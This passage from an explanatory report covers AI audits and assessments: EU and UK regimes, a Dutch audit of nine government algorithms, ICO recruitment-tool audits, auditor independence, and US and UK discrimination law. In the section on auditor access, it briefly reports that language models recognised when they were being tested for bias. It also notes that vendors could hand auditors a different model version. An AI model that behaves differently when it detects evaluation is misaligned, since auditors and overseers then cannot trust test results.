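All four criteria must hold, so the overall finding is "not met". The employer may still be able to use the tool. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), UK law has generally allowed solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge the decisions. The employer can either have recruiters read the applications, or acknowledge that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards.

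There is some evidence that real employers make this mistake. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) summarises the finding as most employers thinking they were using decision support when in practice they had no meaningful human involvement. The ICO, as quoted by Keystone Law (2026), says more cautiously that many employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". Such a small group of volunteers can't show how common the problem is in Britain, though employers with something to hide were probably less willing to take part.

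One criterion in the ICO's own toolkit requires a documented assessment of whether the processing is truly automated. An employer that mistakenly believed its recruiters were making the decisions could document that belief and meet the criterion, so the criterion would not reliably detect the mistake.

### Four common forms

Organisations undergo AI compliance audits in several legal settings. The audits differ mainly in who the auditor is and how closely they examine the AI system itself.

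| Form | What it covers | Who checks | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | A high-risk system and its provider's quality management | The provider for most listed uses, otherwise an outside body | Before sale, and after a substantial change | Declaration of conformity and CE marking |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body that the organisation hires | Every three years, with yearly checks in between | Certificate |
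| Audit under the EU Digital Services Act | A very large platform's duties under that Act | An outside firm that the platform hires | At least once a year | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| Data protection audit | How an organisation handles personal data | The regulator | When the regulator chooses | Recommendations or enforcement |

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider does this itself for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed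 and monitors the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes facial recognition. A provider of a biometric system can do its own assessment only if it has fully applied official EU standards or specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise an outside organisation called a notified body must assess the system. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

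The vendor of the CV-ranking tool can therefore declare it compliant even if no one outside the company has tested it. An employer that sees the CE mark should ask for the test results behind it. The declaration still has legal force, since the vendor takes responsibility for it and a regulator can later demand the documentation, though the regulator would need a reason to do so.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate will cover, then explains which of the 38 controls in the standard's annex it has adopted and which it has left out. Auditors from a certification body first review the documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. A certificate shows that a vendor has a process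 for dealing with bias, but not that any particular tool is unbiased or meets the AI Act's requirements. The certificate may not cover the product on sale, so a buyer should check its stated scope.

The Digital Services Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess the risks their services pose to society, including risks from the algorithms that recommend content. The auditor checks this assessment along with the company's compliance with its other duties, so part of the work is a compliance audit of an impact assessment. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the audit report includes recommendations. The company then has a month to adopt a plan for carrying them out or to give reasons for refusing.

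Lam and colleagues note that auditors under this Act must analyse three risks before choosing their methods. Inherent risk is the chance that the platform breaks a rule if nothing prevents it. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the violation, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three to estimate the chance of wrongly giving a clean report. If inherent risk is 40% and control risk is 50%, an auditor who wants an overall risk below 5% must keep detection risk below 25%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the platform has no useful checks of its own, detection risk must stay below 12.5%, so the auditor has to test more. The percentages are judgements, but the calculation helps show where testing is most needed.

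### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, has published one of the clearest sets of results. For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), its auditors examined nine algorithms at nine public bodies. They used a framework the Court had developed a year earlier from existing laws and standards. The framework covers governance, data and models, privacy, and IT management, and includes ethical principles in all four areas.

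The auditors reported on 12 main elements, such as bias in the data, access control and whether the body had done a data protection impact assessment. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any element.

| Public body | What the algorithm does | Result | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Met | |
| Fine collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Met | |
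| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Flags welfare payments for councils to check | Met | |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Not met | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide applications for rent benefit | Not met | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps assess state pension applications | Not met | IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Not met | No bias check, no data protection impact assessment |
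| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Not met | Unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | Not met | No insight into the supplier's algorithm, no data protection impact assessment |

The six failures out of nine differed greatly. None of the six bodies could show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data, and for three of them this kind of weakness was the main problem. It is serious, since someone could alter the data or the code without permission, but the Court had been finding similar faults in ordinary government IT for years. The police and the identity data office had problems more directly related to algorithms. The pass-or-fail result is the same for all six, so the findings on each element are much more informative.

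The identity data office had hired a supplier to build and run its algorithm without clear contract terms on how it should work. As a result, the office did not know which features of a photo the algorithm used and could not check whether it still worked properly. If the algorithm rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often, the office would not have known. The Court did not find that this was happening. In most of the nine cases, nobody had checked for bias, so the auditors could not rule it out. The lack of a bias check is a compliance finding, and a bias audit would be needed to establish whether the results were unequal.

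The business support scheme had a similar gap. The algorithm approved low-risk applications automatically and officials decided the rest, so a person was involved in every rejection. But the agency had not compared the applications with the decisions, so it was unclear whether it had approved and rejected the right ones.

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, and both complex ones failed. The sample is too small to conclude much from this. The Court also chose algorithms it thought likely to cause problems, and it warns against generalising from the results to the whole government.

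The audit led to changes. In its reply, published by the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), the identity data office said it had written the missing data protection impact assessment and set requirements for its supplier. The responsible minister asked each body's own technology and privacy officers whether the body could safely keep using its algorithm, and accepted their assurances, which is weaker than an independent check. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

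An audit of nine algorithms also leaves most of the government's algorithms unexamined. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public bodies reported using or having used 433 AI systems. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the public register. The Court also concluded that public bodies have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. An auditor who relies on that classification to choose systems could miss the ones that most need an audit.

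### The British audits of recruitment tools

The ICO audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024, with their consent. Its auditors covered ten areas, including transparency, security, bias and human review. They read policies, interviewed staff and examined design documents and management records. The audits excluded generative AI and tools that analyse biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews.

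The auditors made 296 recommendations. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. This high acceptance rate is limited evidence of success, because agreeing to a recommendation takes little effort and companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more cooperative than most. The ICO went back to some companies with serious outstanding problems and found that they had "undertaken work towards" implementing its advice. The ICO doesn't report how many of the 296 recommendations the companies had completed.

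The findings are more useful, because they show how a duty can go unmet even when each organisation has the right document. One vendor's privacy policy referred candidates to the employers' policies for details, and the employers' policies referred them back to the vendor. The contracts didn't make clear who had to inform candidates, so neither the vendor nor the employers did so properly. An auditor who looked at one organisation at a time might have accepted its reference to the other's policy as sufficient.

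In some companies, people reviewed the tool's output without any formal procedure. These reviewers were typically untrained, and their reviews were neither consistent nor thorough.

The 2026 work on employers can't show whether the vendors audited in 2024 kept their promises, because it examined the companies that use recruitment tools rather than those that make them. The ICO's *Key findings* concludes that, overall, both groups have more work to do to respect people's information rights. The regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that it believed were using automated decisions in recruitment, and they committed to improve, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. Those commitments don't show whether the organisations' practices improved.

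### The audit of New York City's AI governance

The New York State Comptroller's audit of how the city governs its own use of AI is a better example of a follow-up, because the auditors returned to the same organisation with the same recommendations. This audit is separate from the Comptroller's audit of the hiring law. The original audit, published in 2023, covered January 2019 to November 2022 and examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the child welfare agency. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that it found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches".

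The Comptroller made three recommendations: adopt a unified framework for AI, identify the gaps in existing policy, and implement policies to close them. The follow-up report of 27 August 2026 rates all three "partially implemented", according to Smart Cities Dive. By April 2026 the city had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and started developing a risk assessment process. It had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools, its data quality procedures, its monitoring of accuracy and bias, or its definition of acceptable use.

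"Partially implemented" is a fair description, but it can mean anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished policy. The list of unfinished tasks is more informative because it includes most of the controls that would affect people whose cases an algorithm handles. Setting up a committee and writing a definition are easier than producing a working check for bias, so an auditor who gave equal credit for each would overstate the city's progress.

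The city also had no complete inventory of its AI tools. Agencies reported their own tools, and risk assessments were voluntary. The city replied that its March 2026 annual report had listed a record number of algorithmic tools, but a longer list can still be incomplete. Without a complete inventory, an auditor can't draw a random sample or say what share of systems complies. None of the New York State agencies in a 2025 audit by the State Comptroller had periodically reviewed or audited its AI, according to Government Technology.

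The City Council has since required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to evaluate the tools' risks and handle complaints from the public. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the budget included six positions for the office, but it had announced nothing further about the office's work.

### When a company writes its own rules

The Dutch and New York auditors applied requirements from outside the organisation, but some newer laws have auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require developers of the most advanced AI models to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first such requirement in any state. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which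 explains how it will test for and control dangerous capabilities.

This approach makes sense because the technology changes quickly, and legislators would struggle to write detailed tests that still made sense two years later. Developers know the most about their models, and an audit makes it harder for them to publish commitments and then ignore them.

But the audit can only be as demanding as the framework. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and not to release any model that scores above a stated threshold. A second promises to run "appropriate" tests and consider the results. The first could fail its audit for skipping one test, while the second could pass after doing much less, because an auditor would find it hard to say what counts as a violation. Developers that expect audits therefore have a reason to make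 vaguer promises, or to weaken a commitment shortly before they would break it.

A legislature can limit this problem by specifying what the framework must contain and requiring developers to publish and explain every change. The auditor can help by listing the commitments that were too vague to test. A reader could then see that a company had met all 12 audit criteria, but that another 20 commitments in its framework could not be tested.

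### Harms that no criterion covers

Even with precise and demanding criteria, an audit can show only whether an organisation has met them. It does not reveal harms that nobody thought to include. The Dutch algorithm for traffic fines met every requirement, and the agency had good arrangements for the quality of the address data, which is reassuring for drivers who worry about getting someone else's fine. But the result does not show whether the fines are too high for people who struggle to pay them, because none of the 12 elements concerns the size of a fine.

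That omission is reasonable, because the size of fines is a matter for legislators, not a fault in the software. Other omissions concern the system itself. New York's hiring law, for example, leaves out disability.

Adding criteria helps only once someone has identified the harm. An auditor could start from the organisation's impact assessment, if there is one, and match each predicted harm to a criterion. The audit report should list any unmatched harms under their own heading, so that a reader who sees "all criteria met" also sees what the auditor didn't check. Auditors may resist this because a client that has paid for a clean report won't want a list of possible harms attached to it.

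## Judging the auditor: access, independence and standards

A clean audit report is reassuring only if the auditor could have found a problem and was free to report it. Readers can often judge both by checking what the auditor could access, who hired them and what standards they followed.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose several auditors examine the CV-ranking tool, each with a different kind of access.

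| Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | Missing figures, impossible ratios, exaggerated claims | Whether the figures are true |
| Queries to the tool | Whether changing a name or hobby changes the score | How the employer's real applicants fare |
| Outcome data | Unequal selection rates or error rates | Why they are unequal |
| Code and training data | A biased label, a missing group, a programming error | How the finished tool behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |
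| Internal documents and staff | Ignored warnings, rejected alternatives, skipped checks | Whether the staff's account matches the tool's results |

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished system with inputs they choose. Developers can train very different models on the same data, or with the same procedure, so neither the data nor the procedure shows how the model in use will behave. Cen and Alur compare querying a system to crash-testing a car. Querying reveals few trade secrets, and the auditor can repeat the same test after the vendor changes the model.

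Cen and Alur also say that the answers are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong. In Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, language models asked about a set of near-identical applications usually recognised that they were being tested for bias. A vendor could also give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use, a kind of manipulation that Cen and Alur list as a problem for future work. An auditor can reduce the risk by resubmitting some real applications and comparing the new scores with those in the employer's records.

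Querying a system also gives auditors poor evidence of why it behaves as it does. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. Outsiders might have noticed angry posts spreading, but they would have struggled to trace this to the weights. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weights.

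An auditor who has the source code may still be unable to explain a system's behaviour. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) notes that engineers at large companies rarely understand how every part of a platform works, and that harmful behaviour seldom comes from one identifiable line. Code audits work better on small, self-contained programs. In one such audit, computer scientists found that a DNA-matching program contained an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA didn't match.

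The institute surveys six methods for inspecting social media platforms. Most of them would also work on a recruitment website.

| Method | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the code or a plain-English description of its steps | Slow, and may not reveal the effects on users |
| User survey | Asks users what they experienced | Memory is unreliable, and the answers can't establish causes |
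| Scraping audit | Collects what the website displays, using a program | A small change in the page layout can break the program |
| API audit | Requests data through an interface that the platform provides for programs | The platform may not offer the data the auditor needs |
| Sock-puppet audit | Creates automated accounts that pose as users | Invented users only approximate real ones |
| Crowd-sourced audit | Recruits real users to record what they see | Needs custom tools, which researchers had so far shown to work only on desktop computers |

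The institute warns that none of these is enough on its own. A regulator also needs to read a company's written policies and interview its staff, because a test of outputs can't show whether the company knew about a problem.

Even a thorough audit goes out of date. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that some companies retrain their models weekly or daily, so earlier test results may no longer hold. An audit report on a hiring tool can therefore be obsolete well before the end of the year that New York's law allows between audits.

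### How the burden of proof affects access

A company's willingness to share evidence depends partly on what the auditor assumes without that evidence. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts by assuming either that the system complies or that it doesn't.

Suppose a rule allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between men's and women's selection rates, and the CV-ranking tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women. If the employer hands over records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the gap is 2.3 standard errors above the limit. (A standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance.) The usual threshold for a one-sided test is 1.64, so an auditor who assumed compliance can reject that assumption. If the employer hands over only one month's records, for 40 men and 40 women with the same selection rates, the gap is 0.5 standard errors above the limit. The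 auditor then has to let the tool pass, so the employer gains by withholding data.

If the auditor instead assumes that the tool breaks the rule, this employer fails with either set of records. An employer whose tool selects 50% of men and 48% of women would pass with the larger set and fail with the smaller one, so it has a good reason to share all its records.

The drawback is that small employers may be unable to prove that a fair tool is fair. Even if the tool selected exactly half of each group, the employer would need records for about 136 men and 136 women. A regulator could record such cases as undetermined, as with any criterion that an auditor can't check.

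Cen and Alur note that a significance test can reject its starting assumption but never confirm it. An auditor who starts by assuming that a tool is fair therefore can't produce a statistically significant finding that it is. New York's law doesn't specify which assumption to start from, although its rules refer to a "statistically significant" audit.

### What makes an auditor independent

Under DSIT's definition, a firm can be a "third-party" auditor even if the provider pays it. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) call such a firm second-party in *Going pro?* and reserve "third-party" for reviewers who have no contract with the provider.

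Who chooses the auditor may matter as much as who pays. A vendor can pick a firm known for leniency, and a firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms choose and pay their auditors but sets limits. A firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit.

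The last limit exists because an auditor who helped design a company's bias checks would later be judging their own advice. This conflict could easily arise in Britain, where 225 of the 524 firms selling AI assurance are AI developers and only 84 specialise in assurance, according to DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Consulting, advice and training are one of the two main groups of products these firms sell.

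A client that controls publication can withhold a bad result, as some New York employers did. The pymetrics auditors guarded against this with an agreement that let them publish after 30 days. A company can also influence a report before it is written. Human rights groups accused Facebook's executives of delaying and narrowing an assessment of the company's effects in India.

### Internal, commissioned and uninvited audits

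Internal auditors usually have the most access, and they can get a problem fixed before anyone outside the company is harmed. US banking regulators have recommended that internal auditors work separately from the team that builds or uses the model. But the company decides what happens to their findings. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower.

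A commissioned auditor can combine good access with an outside view, and isn't always lenient towards the company that pays. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead a civil rights audit. The final report described some of the company's decisions as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Murphy had a reputation to protect, and the groups that had demanded the audit were waiting to read it, which probably encouraged candor. Both incentives are weaker for a small firm that audits a hiring tool for a private client.

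Uninvited auditors, such as academics and journalists, have the least reason to be lenient, and they choose their own questions. *The Wall Street Journal*, for instance, set up 100 automated accounts to study what TikTok's algorithm recommended. But uninvited auditors generally have to work from a system's outputs, and often depend on public pressure to get anything changed. They also have their own incentives, since a newspaper gains more from a striking result than a dull one.

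A regulator can combine several of these strengths because it can demand documents and doesn't need the company's fee, but its capacity is limited. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum regards delegating checks to private auditors as a weaker form of regulation that could cover many more systems, and suggests using these checks to supplement regulators' own inspections.

### Audit washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the term "audit washing" in 2022. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, they apply it to inadequate audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work. One example is HireVue, a hiring-software vendor, which advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and people could read the result only after signing a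 nondisclosure agreement.

The paper also describes a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services in the same period. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, so a company can do well in one while breaking the law.

The paper's main case study, Facebook's civil rights audit, fits the term less well because the auditors criticised the company severely and so gave no false assurance. But nothing obliged Facebook to act, and it said it would not make every change they recommended. Better auditors wouldn't have solved that problem, but requiring Facebook to respond publicly to each recommendation might have helped.

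In focus groups for the 2024 DSIT study, members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks. People who rely on these shortcuts are especially easy to mislead because they would have little reason to ask what an auditor had tested.

The main remedies each deal with a different part of the problem:

- **Published methods** let outsiders check the work, as researchers did with the random scores in some New York audits.
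- **Accreditation** lets an outside body examine auditors before clients rely on them. It can establish competence, but an accredited auditor still depends on clients for income.
- **Liability** gives auditors a reason to be careful. Financial auditors can be liable to outsiders for missing a misstatement. In AI auditing, the lack of agreed standards makes it hard to say what a careful auditor would have found, and the German Marshall Fund paper warns that fear of lawsuits could make audits useless.
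- **Protected access for researchers** makes uninvited audits safer. A US judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service isn't a crime under federal computer-fraud law. A company might still bring a civil claim.

Publishing audit methods seems the best place to start, because it costs little and makes the other remedies easier to apply. A court or an accreditation body can't judge an auditor's work without knowing what the auditor did. An auditor can report the sample, the tests and the limits on access without revealing the model, which matters because companies will object that full disclosure could expose trade secrets.

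### Professional standards

In 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum reported that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market with no guarantee of their quality. It based this on interviews and workshops with people in the field, some of whom feared a "wild west". The forum added that an audit without agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance.

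DSIT's 2025 roadmap considers three ways to improve the quality of AI audits in Britain: certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. DSIT favours starting with individuals because it thinks the market is too immature for the other two. Certifying a method now, for example, might suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. DSIT planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills auditors need and map the information that clients should give them. Separately, it set aside £11 million for new assurance techniques.

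BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium. Work started in June 2026 for an initial period of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. All three documents were still in progress later in 2026, according to *One year on*, an update from techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry group.

Standards for certifying AI management systems have advanced faster. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers conflicts of interest, auditors' competence, liability and how to set the length of an audit. Rules on length are useful because certification bodies compete for clients, and one could otherwise win business by offering a shorter audit.

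National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In Britain, UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the national standards body, which announced it in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). In August 2026 UKAS also accredited a scheme that certifies individual ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, according to PECB (2026), the company that runs it.

A buyer can now check whether an accredited body issued a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is an improvement on 2022. But these credentials concern how an organisation manages AI, and are not evidence that an auditor can choose a suitable fairness measure or notice that a vendor has pooled applicants from different jobs.

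More standards won't necessarily make audits more thorough. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, who broadly wanted accreditation but disagreed about who should provide it. Some said standards narrow audits in practice. For example, an auditor hired to check a list of controls may notice unequal scores but have nowhere on the form to report them.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

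- Which version of the system did the auditor examine, and has the provider changed or retrained it since?
- What could the auditor query, read and ask about, and what did the client refuse to provide?
- Who chose the data, and does it resemble the people on whom the deployer will use the system?
- What did the client exclude from the audit?
- Who chose and paid the auditor, and has the auditor sold the client advice or software?
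- Could the client have stopped publication, and is this the full report or a summary?
- What result would have counted as a failure, and has this auditor ever reported one?
- What did the client change afterwards, and who checked?

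## What an audit or assessment is worth in a discrimination case

Lawyers in a discrimination case will ask an auditor most of these questions, but they also have to show which part of the claim the audit supports. A US disparate impact claim has three steps, and an impact ratio is relevant only to the first.

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Supreme Court held that practices that disproportionately exclude minority candidates can be illegal regardless of the employer's intent, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination.

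### The three steps

An applicant must first show that a specific practice causes a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

The law firm Parsons Behle & Latimer (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men. A warehouse whose staff carry 100-pound sacks could probably justify the rule, but an accountancy firm couldn't. The warehouse might still lose a discrimination case if a cheap trolley could do the lifting.

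| Step | Who must prove it | Bias audit | Impact assessment | Compliance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice causes a disparity | Applicant | Selection rates for the job, with a significance test | A prediction that the group would do worse | Logs that show whether the tool or a recruiter rejected people |
| The practice is job-related and necessary | Employer | Little, unless it includes validation | The employer's reasons for using the tool | Whether the employer validated the tool for this job |
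| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Applicant | Results for other models or cut-offs | Options the employer considered and rejected | Whether the employer followed its own policy for choosing between them |

Suppose the CV-ranking tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for an accounting job, and the gap is statistically significant. The women have good evidence for the first step. The employer may win on the second step with a validation study in which accountants with high scores made fewer errors in their first year. But an expert for the women then removes employment gaps from the model's inputs, and the new version predicts errors equally well and selects 50% of the men and 47% of the women. If the employer still refuses to switch, the women can win. The original tool's impact ratio was 0.80 at every step, so the ratio alone couldn't have settled the case.

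Real alternatives usually involve a trade-off. The fairer model that the pymetrics auditors found was also less accurate, so lawyers could argue at length about whether it would have met the employer's needs.

A good ratio doesn't clear an employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a test that wrongly screens out one group at an earlier stage. Someone who can prove intentional discrimination doesn't need a low ratio. Few audits cover disability, but a disabled applicant can sue over a test that screens them out because of their disability, without comparing groups.

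### Justification in Europe and the UK

European and UK law on indirect discrimination also starts with a disadvantage to a group, but has no four-fifths rule for measuring it. The employer can then justify the practice if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 calls this "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

The main difference is that in the United States the applicant has to prove that a better alternative exists, whereas in the UK the employer has to justify its choice. A UK tribunal can ask why the employer didn't use a less harmful method, and can weigh the harm to the group against the importance of the aim. So an impact assessment that compares several tools and gives good reasons for the choice would be more useful to a British employer than a ratio alone.

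British claimants also don't have to explain why a gap exists. The Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where older and minority ethnic candidates had passed a civil service test less often than others and nobody knew why. The ruling helps people who challenge an opaque model, although they still need to show that the practice put them at a disadvantage.

A public body can break the law by failing to test an AI system for bias. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court also found the force's data protection impact assessment inadequate. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Private employers don't have this duty, so a missing audit usually weakens their defence but doesn't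 itself break the law.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, and the Justice Department later dropped the theory from their own cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

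In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered that they were not. In its view, disparate impact is a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination", so an employer should be liable only if the figures strongly suggest intent. The phrase echoes a 2009 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia, who suggested this reading as one way to reconcile the doctrine with equal protection.

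The administration's main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers into discriminating. An employer that fears a low ratio can protect itself by hiring with an eye to race until the numbers balance. The Justice Department says that the EEOC's guidelines did put this pressure on employers. It draws three practical conclusions from the opinion:

- an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose;
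- an applicant must show that the specific practice directly caused the disparity;
- the applicant's alternative must be equally effective for the employer.

The pressure exists, since a vendor can always raise a ratio by adjusting a model until the selection rates match. But the existing defence protects an employer whose tool measures what the job requires. The first conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the statute's history. The Supreme Court eased the employer's burden in a similar way in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), and Congress passed the 1991 provisions largely to reverse that decision.

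The change would matter a great deal for software, because a model can pick up old hiring patterns without anyone intending it to. If a low ratio counts only as evidence of intent, people rejected by such a model may have no federal claim, however large the gap.

The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact does not change Title VII or prevent private suits, as Zheliabovskii points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Epstein Becker Green describes the opinion as binding only the EEOC. Other federal agencies usually follow such opinions too, but courts don't have to. In *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), Crowell & Moring warns that employers can still be liable and expects defendants to borrow the department's arguments. The opinion also concerns only Title VII, and claims about age and disability rest on separate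 statutes.

Former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that takes the opinion as permission to stop testing could lose a private lawsuit over a gap it would otherwise have found and fixed. Applicants are also worse off, because few can afford the investigation a federal agency could have carried out.

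### What the states now require

Several states have their own rules for AI in employment. None of the four below requires a bias audit like New York City's.

| State | In force | Main duties | Role of testing or assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 October 2025 | Don't discriminate through automated systems; keep records for four years | Testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence |
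| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Don't use AI with a discriminatory effect; tell employees about its use | No duty to test |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it | Tell people about automated decisions; offer corrections and, in some cases, human review | The legislature repealed the duty to do impact assessments |
| Connecticut | 1 October 2027 | Tell applicants and employees about the tool | Courts may consider evidence of testing |

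California's rules come closest to defining what an audit is worth in a discrimination case. They make anti-bias testing relevant to both the claim and the defence, but they do not give an employer immunity for having tested. A court can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, the results, and what the employer did about them. An old audit that pooled data from other companies' applicants should therefore carry little weight, and an audit that found a serious gap could count against an employer that ignored it.

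The Illinois law applies to AI that has a discriminatory effect, so applicants don't have to prove intent. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. Officials haven't settled how employers should notify people. The state published detailed draft rules for comment but had postponed them as of 16 June 2026, Cunningham and Witt report. Under Connecticut's law, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim.

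Colorado went furthest, but its 2024 AI Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk management programmes and complete annual impact assessments. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The AI company xAI is challenging the law in court, which could delay the replacement too.

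Critics had said the original duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the law.

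People learn from notices that software is involved, but notices contain no selection rates. Someone who suspects discrimination therefore still has to find the evidence for the first step of a case.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, whose recruitment software many large companies use, shows how hard that is. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and been rejected every time. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have been a proxy for his race.

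Workday replied that it only supplied software. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley, a position the agency seems unlikely to take today. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2024). But she let the disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The complaint alleged that employers had given Workday part of the job of rejecting and recommending applicants.

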